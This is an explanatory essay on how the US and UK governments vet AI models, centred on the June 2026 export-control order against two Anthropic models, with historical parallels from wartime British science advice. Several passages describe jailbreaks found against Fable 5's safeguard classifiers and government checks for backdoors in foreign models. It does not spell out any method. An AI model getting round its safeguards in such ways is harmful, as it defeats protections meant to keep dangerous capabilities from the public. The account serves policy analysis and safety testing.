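# Trusted individuals and standing institutions in government vetting of AI

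## What does it mean for a government to vet AI, and who does it?

Technical vetting of AI is the testing or expert examination of an AI system to inform a government decision about it. The decision may concern a chatbot that a tax office wants to buy, a new model that millions of citizens will use within weeks, or a foreign model that anyone can download. Few presidents or ministers can make the technical judgement themselves, so some rely on a handful of individuals they trust and others on permanent teams of government testers. The United States and Britain have used both arrangements, sometimes at once, and since 2023 each has had a public institute whose main work is testing the most advanced models.

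### What governments vet

Governments were buying software badly long before language models existed, and in 2014 the US set up two units in response to that problem. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing for the federal government, created 18F, a team of engineers and designers who helped other agencies build and buy software. After the failed launch of the health-insurance site HealthCare.gov, the White House created the US Digital Service (USDS), which sent engineers into agencies to repair troubled systems. Both units gave officials someone in-house who could judge a contractor's work, though neither was set up to test AI. GSA closed 18F in March 2025, some weeks after President Trump turned USDS into the US DOGE Service. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, set up in 2022, promotes the use of AI in the armed forces and develops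 ways to test it.

Civilian agencies can now try out AI products on USAi, a GSA platform. More than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year (Bordoloi, 2026, *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*). Under a March 2026 agreement, the Commerce Department's model testers are helping GSA work out how to measure performance, security and functionality in agency staff's actual workflows (NIST, 2026, *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*). A buyer wants to know whether the product works and whether it is safe to put the agency's data into it.

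Powerful models need a different kind of examination before a developer releases them to the public. This is called pre-deployment evaluation, and the US and UK institutes both do it. The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name follows a September 2026 executive order in which Trump told agencies to stop using the term "AI", according to Giella (2026), *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. By May 2026 the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased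 models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

The UK institute opened in November 2023 under Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. It was also called the AI Safety Institute at first, and was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI says it has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. It had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025.

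The US institute's current mandate, as set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, includes looking for backdoors and covert malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems and tracking how widely those systems have spread. In practice this mostly means Chinese models. For Britain, whether a developer cooperates matters more than whether it is foreign, because American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction build most of the leading models.

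### One exercise, step by step

In the summer of 2026 the US institute examined GLM-5.2, a model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released on 16 June. Z.ai published the model's weights (its trained parameters), so anyone can run a copy. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the methods in full, which makes the case a good example of how vetting works.

The testers downloaded the model's weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which required nobody's permission. They ran the model on their own cloud servers rather than through Z.ai's online service, which might have given different results. For unreleased American models, both institutes depend on voluntary access, which the developer may withdraw. The US agreements allow testing before and after release and waive the terms of service so that evaluators may try to break a model's safeguards, as NIST (2026) told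 its advisory committee. The UK's AI Security Institute asked for more in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*: a version of the model without its trained refusals, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, the means to train the model further, and regular talks with the developer's own testers. Outside evaluators often get much less. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that limited access, limited information and little time were common, and warned that all three weaken the results.

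Evaluators then choose tests. They start from a path to harm, such as a novice using a model to break into a company network, and look for tasks that would reveal whether the model helps. Automated question sets are quick and broad. Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer. Domain experts can probe the model by hand, and human uplift studies compare people using the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as a search engine. The UK institute described three tiers of testing in its pilot scheme. Automated tests take a week or two, including the write-up. Worrying results lead to another week or two of manual work, then to expert studies that can run for several weeks.

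Whether the tests are public also matters, because public questions may have been in a model's training data. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, rated the model's coding ability roughly between two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On its own private software test, the US institute found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6, so a buyer with only Z.ai's scores would have overestimated it.

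Testers make many choices that can change a model's score. For example, a prompt supplied by Z.ai raised GLM-5.2's mathematics results by 5–10%. To check their set-up, the testers reproduced the developer's published scores on two benchmarks. They turned off the American comparison models' system-level safeguards to measure what the models could do, and turned them back on to measure what the models would refuse.

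To put everything on one scale, the institute borrowed item response theory, a method from exam marking. Each model *i* gets an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are then e raised to the power θᵢ − δⱼ, so a fixed gap in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. On the institute's published scale, a gap of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. The testers fitted the model to results from 35 AI systems on 15 benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. A single score is convenient for officials, but it hides differences between skills. In a separate fit for hacking skills alone, GLM-5.2 matched an AI system released only four months earlier.

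Good evaluators write much of their report before they start testing. The UK institute drafts its methods and the form of the expected claims before it receives the model, so it has less to improvise as the release date approaches. The US institute attached error margins to its GLM-5.2 scores and published on 17 July, a month after the release. Publishing faster makes results less precise. When the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, they published within a week of its release. Hosting problems had limited them to a few tests, and their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability rested on one benchmark of 41 tasks, as they acknowledged in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

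Finally, the institutes share their findings with those who can use them. The UK institute reports to the developer before release. The US institute also passes results to national security agencies through an interagency taskforce that it chairs. The taskforce's members include the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy. The public sees only part of this information. The UK institute keeps the details of its methods confidential so that developers cannot game them, and it withholds results that are commercially sensitive or bear on national security.

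### Testing is not deciding

None of these steps settles what should happen to the model. The AI Safety Institute (2024) said early on that it did not aim to label any system "safe" and was not responsible for release decisions. Ilott, its then director, and Leung, its technology chief, added in *Our First Year* that the tests gave governments a basis for deciding whether to intervene but were not "government safety certificates".

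Who decides depends on what is being tested. An agency decides whether to buy a product. A developer normally decides whether to release its own model, unless a government finds a legal way to stop it. An open-weight Chinese model has usually been released already, so officials decide only whether to allow it on government systems and what to tell everyone else.

There is good reason to separate testing a model from deciding whether its risks are acceptable. A test can measure how often a model breaks into a simulated network, but whether that risk is worth the model's benefits is a political question that should be answered by people voters can remove. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) likewise leaves decisions on acceptable risk to a government accountable to Parliament. The committee also found that Britain has no power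 to halt a deployment and no definition of acceptable harm, so ministers have no agreed threshold for judging an alarming test result. The UK institute has wanted to set such thresholds in advance, which would tie testing more closely to the decision.

In practice, testing and deciding are not fully separate, because testers choose what the decider sees. GLM-5.2 refused most of the institute's 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of the ten tasks that involved building working exploits without that framing. The institute reported both findings, but a summary that quoted only one would have pushed an official towards a quite different decision. Capture, in which a public body's work steadily shifts towards the interests of a group it should judge or serve impartially, can happen this way without anyone falsifying results.

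### Trusted people and standing teams

Personal vetting gets its authority from a leader's trust in particular people and has no fixed criteria or permanent staff. A pure example is a president who calls two engineers he knows and acts on their opinion of a model. Standing capacity is a permanent team whose mandate, budget, staff and methods do not depend on one person. Most real arrangements fall somewhere between these two extremes.

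Four questions place a case on that scale. The first is who authorised the vetting. It may rest on a leader's informal request, a minister's decision, an executive order or, strongest of all, a statutory basis, meaning that the legislature created or protects the body by law. The second is whether the criteria are written down. Others can hold testers to a plan written before the model arrives, whereas an adviser's general impression can shift with the conversation. The third is who keeps the records, because if the evidence sits in an adviser's private messages, nobody else can check the finding or repeat the test on the next model. The fourth is what happens when the key person leaves.

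The German sociologist Max Weber dealt with a similar question in *Economy and Society*, published in 1922, after his death. He distinguished legal authority, which people obey because rules confer it on an office, from two kinds that attach to persons: traditional authority, which rests on custom, and charismatic authority, which rests on a leader's extraordinary personal qualities. Officials under legal authority work within set limits and from written files, and the office outlives whoever holds it. When a charismatic leader departs, the followers face a crisis of succession, which they survive only by turning the arrangement into rules or custom. A trusted AI adviser is seldom charismatic in Weber's sense. The adviser's authority comes from the leader, which makes it even more fragile, since it can end when either of them leaves or when they fall out.

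Jade Leung's career shows how real cases can mix trusted individuals with standing institutions. She was the UK AI Security Institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the same time. In September 2026 she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). If she left, the institute would keep its methods and records, but it is harder to say how much Downing Street would still listen to it.

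### Leadership change and durability

Three kinds of leadership change strain a testing body in different ways. A new government may want to end its predecessor's projects, as when Trump replaced Joe Biden in January 2025 or Labour replaced the Conservatives in Britain in July 2024. A new head of government from the same party has less reason to do so but may bring different advisers, as Andy Burnham could when he became prime minister in July 2026. A new head of the testing body can change its priorities without an election. The UK institute has had several heads. Oliver Ilott was director in late 2024, Adam Beaumont was interim director in mid-2026, and by November 2026 de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) were signing as directors in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

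Durability is how much of a body remains after such a change. Five points decide it:

1. Legal existence: whether the body still exists in law or by official order, and how easily a minister or president could abolish it.
2. Staff and money: whether the people who can run the tests are still there, with a budget to pay them.
3. Access to models: whether developers still hand over models, and whether they do so before release.
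4. Publication: whether the body still publishes findings, including ones that the new leadership might dislike.
5. Influence on decisions: whether officials still ask for the findings and act on them.

A body can do well on some points and badly on others. It may keep its building and payroll while nobody in power reads its reports, or lose its director and carry on testing much as before. A new name is weak evidence either way, as the US institute's three names in three years suggest. Influence is the hardest point to judge from outside, because a leader can take a body's advice without saying so, or cite its findings to justify a choice already made. The best evidence of influence is a decision that changed after a test result.

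## How did US officials decide to restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to two models it had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June. The order was the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

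The Commerce Department has a permanent export-control bureau and its own team of model testers, but the judgement behind the order formed in little more than a day of phone calls among a few officials and company executives, so the episode is a good example of personal vetting. Most of the public account comes from anonymous sources on both sides, who contradict each other at several points.

### Who had a say over AI

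In the spring of 2026, no single official ran AI policy in the White House. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been President Trump's AI and crypto "czar", had shaped much of it with Sriram Krishnan, another Silicon Valley adviser. By June, Sacks had moved to a presidential advisory council and Krishnan was about to leave, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council continued their industry-friendly approach.

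Anthropic's Mythos model drew in other officials. In April the company previewed it to a small group of firms under Project Glasswing so that they could fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic considered the model too good at finding and exploiting such flaws for a wider release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent feared attacks on the financial system, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, took his concerns seriously. Anthropic was then fighting the Pentagon in court. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. On 17 April Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the meeting as a sign of a thaw.

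Bessent had no formal responsibility for testing AI. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was too slow. Policy was also unsettled. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Trump first delayed an executive order on advanced models, then on 2 June signed a slimmer one that set up voluntary government access and ruled out mandatory licensing.

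Officials were considering export controls before anyone found a fault in the new models. Anthropic had given the administration a list of 111 organisations due to receive Mythos, and officials approved it. They then learned of about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that they suspected of links to China, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarised. The administration then threatened export controls, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency controls before the June release. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off the telecoms firm as soon as the government asked.

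### From release to shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some of Fable 5's safeguards lifted. These safeguards are chiefly classifiers, separate AI systems that spot risky requests and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic warned in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it was probably impossible to rule out every "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards.

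The US government and the UK institute both helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the US government had then approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic disclosed in its release post that the UK institute had made progress, in a short testing window, towards a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of blocked capabilities. This was arguably a more serious warning than the one that followed, but it does not appear in the published accounts of Washington's decision.

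The warning that mattered came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers found a way round one of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call arranged to discuss something else. They suggested that he tell Bessent, which he did that day. Herrera and Nolan's sources said he also stressed his worry about the hacking abilities of every leading model, not only Anthropic's. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, a Reuters report in Arab News, quotes a source as saying that other technology executives also raised concerns that week.

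On Friday 12 June Lutnick phoned Amodei at Trump's direction. The administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and a source close to Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to do so. Anthropic argued that other public models could already do what the jailbreak allowed. Lutnick's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, anywhere, "until further notice". Failure to comply would bring criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick cited the danger that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might obtain the models, but he gave no details of what had prompted him to act.

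Amodei called back that evening after realising that the company would have to take the models offline. A US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that Lutnick told Amodei this was the aim. Both models were offline by 10 p.m.

Lutnick signed the letter because his department holds the legal power. It is less clear how much of the decision was his. Transformer's July analysis, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, described the outcome as a contest for influence among people the president listened to. It named Sacks, Wiles, Bessent and several business leaders, and included Lutnick only "to a lesser extent".

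### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend and, joined by Cairncross, met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. Chris Fall, who led the US institute, ran technical meetings while Lutnick and Bessent were with Trump at the G7 summit in France. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. Meanwhile, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

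Personal relations mattered on the company's side too. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder with a technical background, spoke several times with Lutnick and Cairncross. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) cites sources who said Amodei took a hands-off role in the Commerce talks to reduce friction, but a source told Axios that he had never stepped back. Inside the government, Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, Transformer reported.

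On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The group contained over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, presumably because officials knew exactly who would be using it.

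Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

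### What the US institute tested

Fall's institute, then called CAISI, seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. Transformer concluded that these evaluations had little influence on what happened. A US official told Axios that the government also ran its own tests once the jailbreak became a concern, but did not say who ran them or whether they came before the letter.

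The timing suggests that testing contributed little to the order. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday, and the letter went out on Friday afternoon. The UK institute, which has a far larger staff, allows a week or two even for its automated tests. Officials must therefore have relied on earlier tests of what the model could do, checked Amazon's finding very quickly, or accepted it without checking.

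The institute had more influence on the terms of the models' return. Anthropic first proposed changes that it thought would be enough. According to the same US official, the institute and the NSA judged them inadequate, and the company had to make further fixes. It trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the institute's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

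If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the order. This and the official's account could both be true, since strong safeguards can still fail against one particular method. But the evidence that would settle the point is not public. According to *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, administration officials had told the institute in early June to stop publishing its evaluations. The descriptions of the institute's findings therefore came from the two interested parties.

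In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required. He would not confirm that Jassy had contacted the White House, and said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risk that the models would spread. S&P Global (2026) reported that when members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said assessment was the job of the US institute, another part of the department. By his account, the institute's tests were the technical basis for the order, but nothing published so far shows that they led to it.

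### An export control on a chatbot

Export controls usually restrict the sale of particular goods, software or technical information. They also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export", which is why the order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to firms selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler said an is-informed letter did not need their formal approval.

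*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the two legal grounds for the restrictions. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the bureau require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

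Lawyers doubted that either ground stretched so far, for several reasons:

- **The item.** Earlier rules had dealt with a model's weights. The department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology.
- **The export.** Anthropic's customers send requests to a model over the internet and never receive a copy. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau took the view that this kind of remote access to software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give it power over remote access, which implies that it lacks that power now.
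- **The scope.** The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national in the world.
- **The procedure.** The 2018 act prescribes an interagency process and public notice for identifying emerging technologies. Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed it, in Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

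Kessler's argument that is-informed letters need no interagency review does not fully answer the procedural objection, because Lutnick also relied on the emerging-technology section. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" and might also conflict with the First Amendment, since courts have treated published code as protected speech. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer that had used Fable 5, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

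The government had some legal and factual support. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. The firm also noted that the bureau could take a more orderly route by publishing a control in a holding category for new technologies, with technical thresholds that would apply to every developer.

### Recklessness, misunderstanding or leverage

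Administration officials blamed Anthropic's attitude. Sacks wrote on X that Amodei had dismissed the jailbreak as minor and refused to fix it. A senior official spoke of the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Others said Anthropic had known that Fable 5 was to be the first test of the new executive order. Officials also claimed that Amodei had been unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to the company denied there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

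Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Sources close to the company denied that it had refused to fix anything. Anthropic later ran Amazon's examples on other models. Several weaker models found the same software flaws, and all eight models tested on the most worrying example produced the same result as Fable 5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it named the models, so others with Amazon's report could check the results, and many outside security experts agreed with its conclusion. Officials told Fox Business that the jailbreak unlocked Fable 5's full hacking abilities, but they published nothing to support this. Anthropic has the better evidence on the narrow question of what Amazon found.

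The order could still have been reasonable. Anthropic had itself judged the Mythos preview too dangerous for general release, as the Center for AI Safety's newsletter pointed out, so the case for releasing Fable 5 depended on its safeguards. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, traced the underlying disagreement to two approaches to restricting models. Under an incremental-risk approach, a government restricts a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary can already do with other tools, so Amazon's finding would hardly have mattered. Under a capability-based approach, a dangerous capability is enough to justify restriction, because nobody can recall a capability once it has spread. Hoefer noted that the second approach is easier to administer but could apply to almost every leading model. The government never said which approach it was using.

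Critics suspected that the restrictions were political leverage. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* recorded speculation that the administration had singled out Anthropic because of its quarrel with the Pentagon. Sacks denied any connection. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cited a single source for another explanation, that a China-linked group had obtained Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls.

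Retaliation alone is unlikely to explain the restrictions, because relations had thawed in April and Bessent and Wiles later tried to reopen the models. OpenAI, which had no such feud with the government, also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model that month at the government's request. But personal mistrust clearly affected how officials received the warning. "They screwed us," one official told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026). A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that if Anthropic could not make its models jailbreak-proof, an "attitude fix" might do, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy", a standard that no laboratory can test a model against. The government also gained from the dispute, because Anthropic promised it earlier access to new models, dedicated staff and computing power for its tests.

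### Where the episode falls on the scale

The vetting had firm formal authority, since the order was issued under an act of Congress by a department with a permanent bureau. In practice it relied mostly on personal trust and access, because the people who weighed the warning were those Trump trusted or those who could get them on the phone. Jassy's warning reached Bessent through a chance remark on a call about something else. A researcher with the same finding but no such access might have waited weeks for an answer.

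Anthropic had no written criteria for what would trigger a restriction or end it. The four House members asked Lutnick 12 questions, including which tests the order was based on, whether other models had the same capability and who would decide on restoring access. A published decision would have answered most of these. The government did not publish the letter, so the public learned its wording from copies leaked to journalists.

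The arrangement also depended heavily on who was in office. Sacks was stepping back, Krishnan was leaving, and one of Cairncross's senior advisers planned to leave too. The legal power will remain after they go. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate with the voluntary scheme. His successors will have those tools but no written account of when to use them.

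The main strength of the process was its speed. The government went from a private warning to a worldwide shutdown in little more than a day, which would have mattered a great deal if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared. It corrected itself within three weeks, after specialists from several agencies had reviewed the safeguards with the company's engineers. Formal rule-making might have taken months at each stage.

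The decision harmed people who had no part in the conversation. Customers lost a product overnight, and Anthropic had only hours to respond to a concern that nobody had given it in writing. Other developers could not learn from the outcome. OpenAI had no knowledge of what was said in the talks between Anthropic and the White House, Axios reported, and was holding its own technical discussions with officials every day while GPT-5.6 was on hold.

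## What do trusted individuals offer that a standing body does not?

Leaders relied on trusted scientists long before AI, and wartime Britain and Cold War Washington are well-documented examples. Defenders of personal vetting say a trusted adviser can move quickly when there is no precedent, reach the leader directly, speak candidly in private, recruit scarce experts, and work free of an agency's habits. These advantages are real, but each has a weakness.

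### The advantages, tested

Speed matters most when nobody has written a procedure yet, as with the June 2026 order against Anthropic. In 1934 Britain had no good defence against bombers, and the Air Ministry asked a small committee under the chemist Henry Tizard to look for one. *The Cavity Magnetron designs which enabled WW 2 microwave radar* (Grant, 2024) dates the key demonstration to 26 February 1935, when Robert Watson-Watt detected an aircraft near Daventry from the radio waves it reflected. According to the novelist and former physicist C. P. Snow (1960), in *Godkin Lecture Series at Harvard University; Lecture #1*, the committee settled on radar within six months and began preparing officers to use it, although decisive experiments were still about a year away.

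Tizard's group was a formal committee with terms of reference, so it is not a pure case of personal vetting. Part of its speed came from trust, since Snow thought officials would never have appointed Tizard if they had not liked and trusted him. The committee also had no working alternative to radar, so it risked little by backing radar early. A government that withdraws a product people already use takes a bigger risk by moving early.

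Direct access lets an adviser's view reach the leader before other offices have softened it. Winston Churchill had this kind of adviser in Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist and close friend who became Lord Cherwell in 1941. Lindemann's Statistical Section gathered figures from across the government, and he sent them to Churchill in personal minutes, often with a draft order for him to sign, according to the Centre for Scientific Archives, which catalogued Lindemann's papers. The historian Langworth, in *Frederick Lindemann*, quotes Churchill's private secretary, Jock Colville, who said that pressure from others seldom worked on Churchill unless the argument itself impressed him. Judging advice this way gives a leader some protection against a bad political argument, but much less against a bad calculation, which a leader without technical training cannot easily spot.

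Private advice can also be blunter than an official report. Before Britain's first atomic test in October 1952, Churchill asked Lindemann "Pop or flop?" and was told "Pop" (International Churchill Society, 2022). The bomb worked, which settled the question at once, but a judgement that an AI model is safe to release may never be confirmed or refuted so clearly. Other people also can't learn from advice that was never written down.

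A trusted person can recruit people whom a ministry would not choose. Tizard insisted on having the physiologist A. V. Hill and the physicist Patrick Blackett, although Hill was an awkward kind of conservative and Blackett a leader of the young scientific left. Closeness to power also attracts recruits. When President Nixon moved the White House science staff's work to the National Science Foundation in 1973, the foundation's director, Guyford Stever, invited several of the staff to follow, but few did. Many were bitter, and others saw the move as a step down, according to Stever's *In War and Peace* (2002). People who join for access to the leader may well leave when they lose that access.

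The best argument for vetting by a trusted individual is that the individual is free of the agency's habits. In 1941 the Royal Air Force judged its night raids on Germany largely by what the crews reported. Lindemann, Churchill's scientific adviser, had a civil servant, David Bensusan-Butt, compare those reports with 633 photographs of targets. At most a third of the aircraft that claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it. Air force commanders, who had little reason to order such a study themselves, disputed the statistics. An outsider with the prime minister's backing could ask for evidence that the agency might have preferred not to collect. But outsiders have their own preferences, and Lindemann was an enthusiastic supporter of bombing.

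### Radar and the two advisers

Lindemann and Tizard had been friends since they were students in Berlin in 1908. In 1935 Churchill was out of office and attacking the government's air defences, so ministers offered him a seat on a defence committee. He accepted on condition that Lindemann joined Tizard's group. Lindemann attacked the priority given to radar and argued for infra-red detection and "aerial mines" instead, according to a summary of Snow (1961) in *The Policy clash*. He lost the argument and then lost his place in the group. In 1940 Churchill became prime minister, Lindemann became his chief scientific adviser, and Tizard lost his position, though neither man's scientific judgement had changed.

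Watson-Watt, who had led the radar work, called Snow's version "nonsense". According to The Harvard Crimson's *Radar Inventor Blasts Snow's Godkin Thesis On Tizard, Lindemann*, he insisted that Lindemann had always supported radar and accused Snow of arranging the facts like a novelist. Snow later conceded that Lindemann might have accepted radar's importance from the start, but maintained that he nearly wrecked the project by putting his own devices first. American Heritage's *Whose Radar* similarly describes Lindemann as more critic than champion, though right to warn about jamming. The quarrel was therefore probably about priorities rather than whether to build radar. It still mattered that Lindemann was one member of a committee. *Salesmen in Power*, The Spectator's 1961 review of Snow's book, noted that his colleagues outnumbered and overruled him.

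### The bombing estimates of 1942

By early 1942 the air force was at risk of losing bombers to the war against German submarines, and a senior minister had told Parliament that the bombing policy was under review. On 30 March Lindemann sent Churchill a one-page calculation. Raids on British cities suggested that a ton of bombs made 100–200 people homeless. A bomber would carry about 3 tons on each of some 14 flights before it was lost, or roughly 40 tons in all. Britain expected to build 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If half their bombs fell on built-up areas, that would be

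10,000 × 40 × ½ = 200,000 tons,

enough to make 20–40 million people homeless. The 58 largest German towns had 22 million inhabitants. Lindemann concluded that most of them would lose their homes and that this would break the spirit of the people.

Tizard, who was then advising on aircraft production, replied on 20 April. He expected fewer bombers and pointed out that Lindemann's method assumed that the air force would lose them all. He also doubted that crews could find their targets at night before new radar aids arrived in 1943.

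| | Lindemann | Tizard |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers delivered by mid-1943 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Share of bombs hitting built-up areas | half | a quarter |
| Tons falling on built-up areas | 200,000 | at most 50,000 |
| Damage per town, compared with the raids on Hull | ten times | three or four times |

Blackett, by then in charge of operational research for the navy, separately judged the estimate six times too high. Lindemann's scaling was also flawed because later bombs would often fall on houses already destroyed. Lindemann barely defended the figures. He told Tizard that he had used a round 10,000 partly to spare the prime minister the arithmetic, and that even Tizard's smaller tonnage would be catastrophic for Germany. Tizard agreed that it would do great damage but doubted it would be decisive, and he feared that Britain might lose the war at sea in the meantime.

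In his minute, Lindemann cited signs of strain in Hull as evidence that bombing would break German morale. Days later, on 8 April, J. D. Bernal and Solly Zuckerman, who had studied the raids on Hull and Birmingham, reported anxiety but no mass anti-social behaviour and no measurable effect on health in either city. In Germany, the damage up to the end of 1942 had little effect on morale or war production.

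Snow also told his Harvard audience that the post-war bombing survey had found Lindemann's estimate ten times too high, and that officials had called Tizard a defeatist, as The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Continues Parable of Government Policy* (1960) reported. Zuckerman traced the tenfold figure to a lecture by Blackett and found nothing about it in the US bombing survey's report on housing, according to an archive summary of his letter of 20 May 1961 to Lord Birkenhead, Lindemann's biographer. He added in a letter of 9 June 1961 that he was sure Blackett was Snow's only source. Blackett was hardly neutral, since he worked for the navy and strongly disliked Lindemann. The physicist R. V. Jones thought Blackett's real objection to the bombing was moral, according to Birkenhead's letter of 6 June 1961.

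Snow also misreported the calculation. In the passage quoted in Wilkie's *Massacre by miscalculation*, Lindemann promises to destroy half the houses in every German town of 50,000 people or more, and Tizard finds the estimate five times too high. Lindemann's minute dealt with towns of over 100,000, and Tizard's tonnage figure was a quarter of Lindemann's, not a fifth. Tizard told the air secretary, Archibald Sinclair, that he did not fundamentally disagree with the bombing policy, only with the idea that so small a force could make it decisive.

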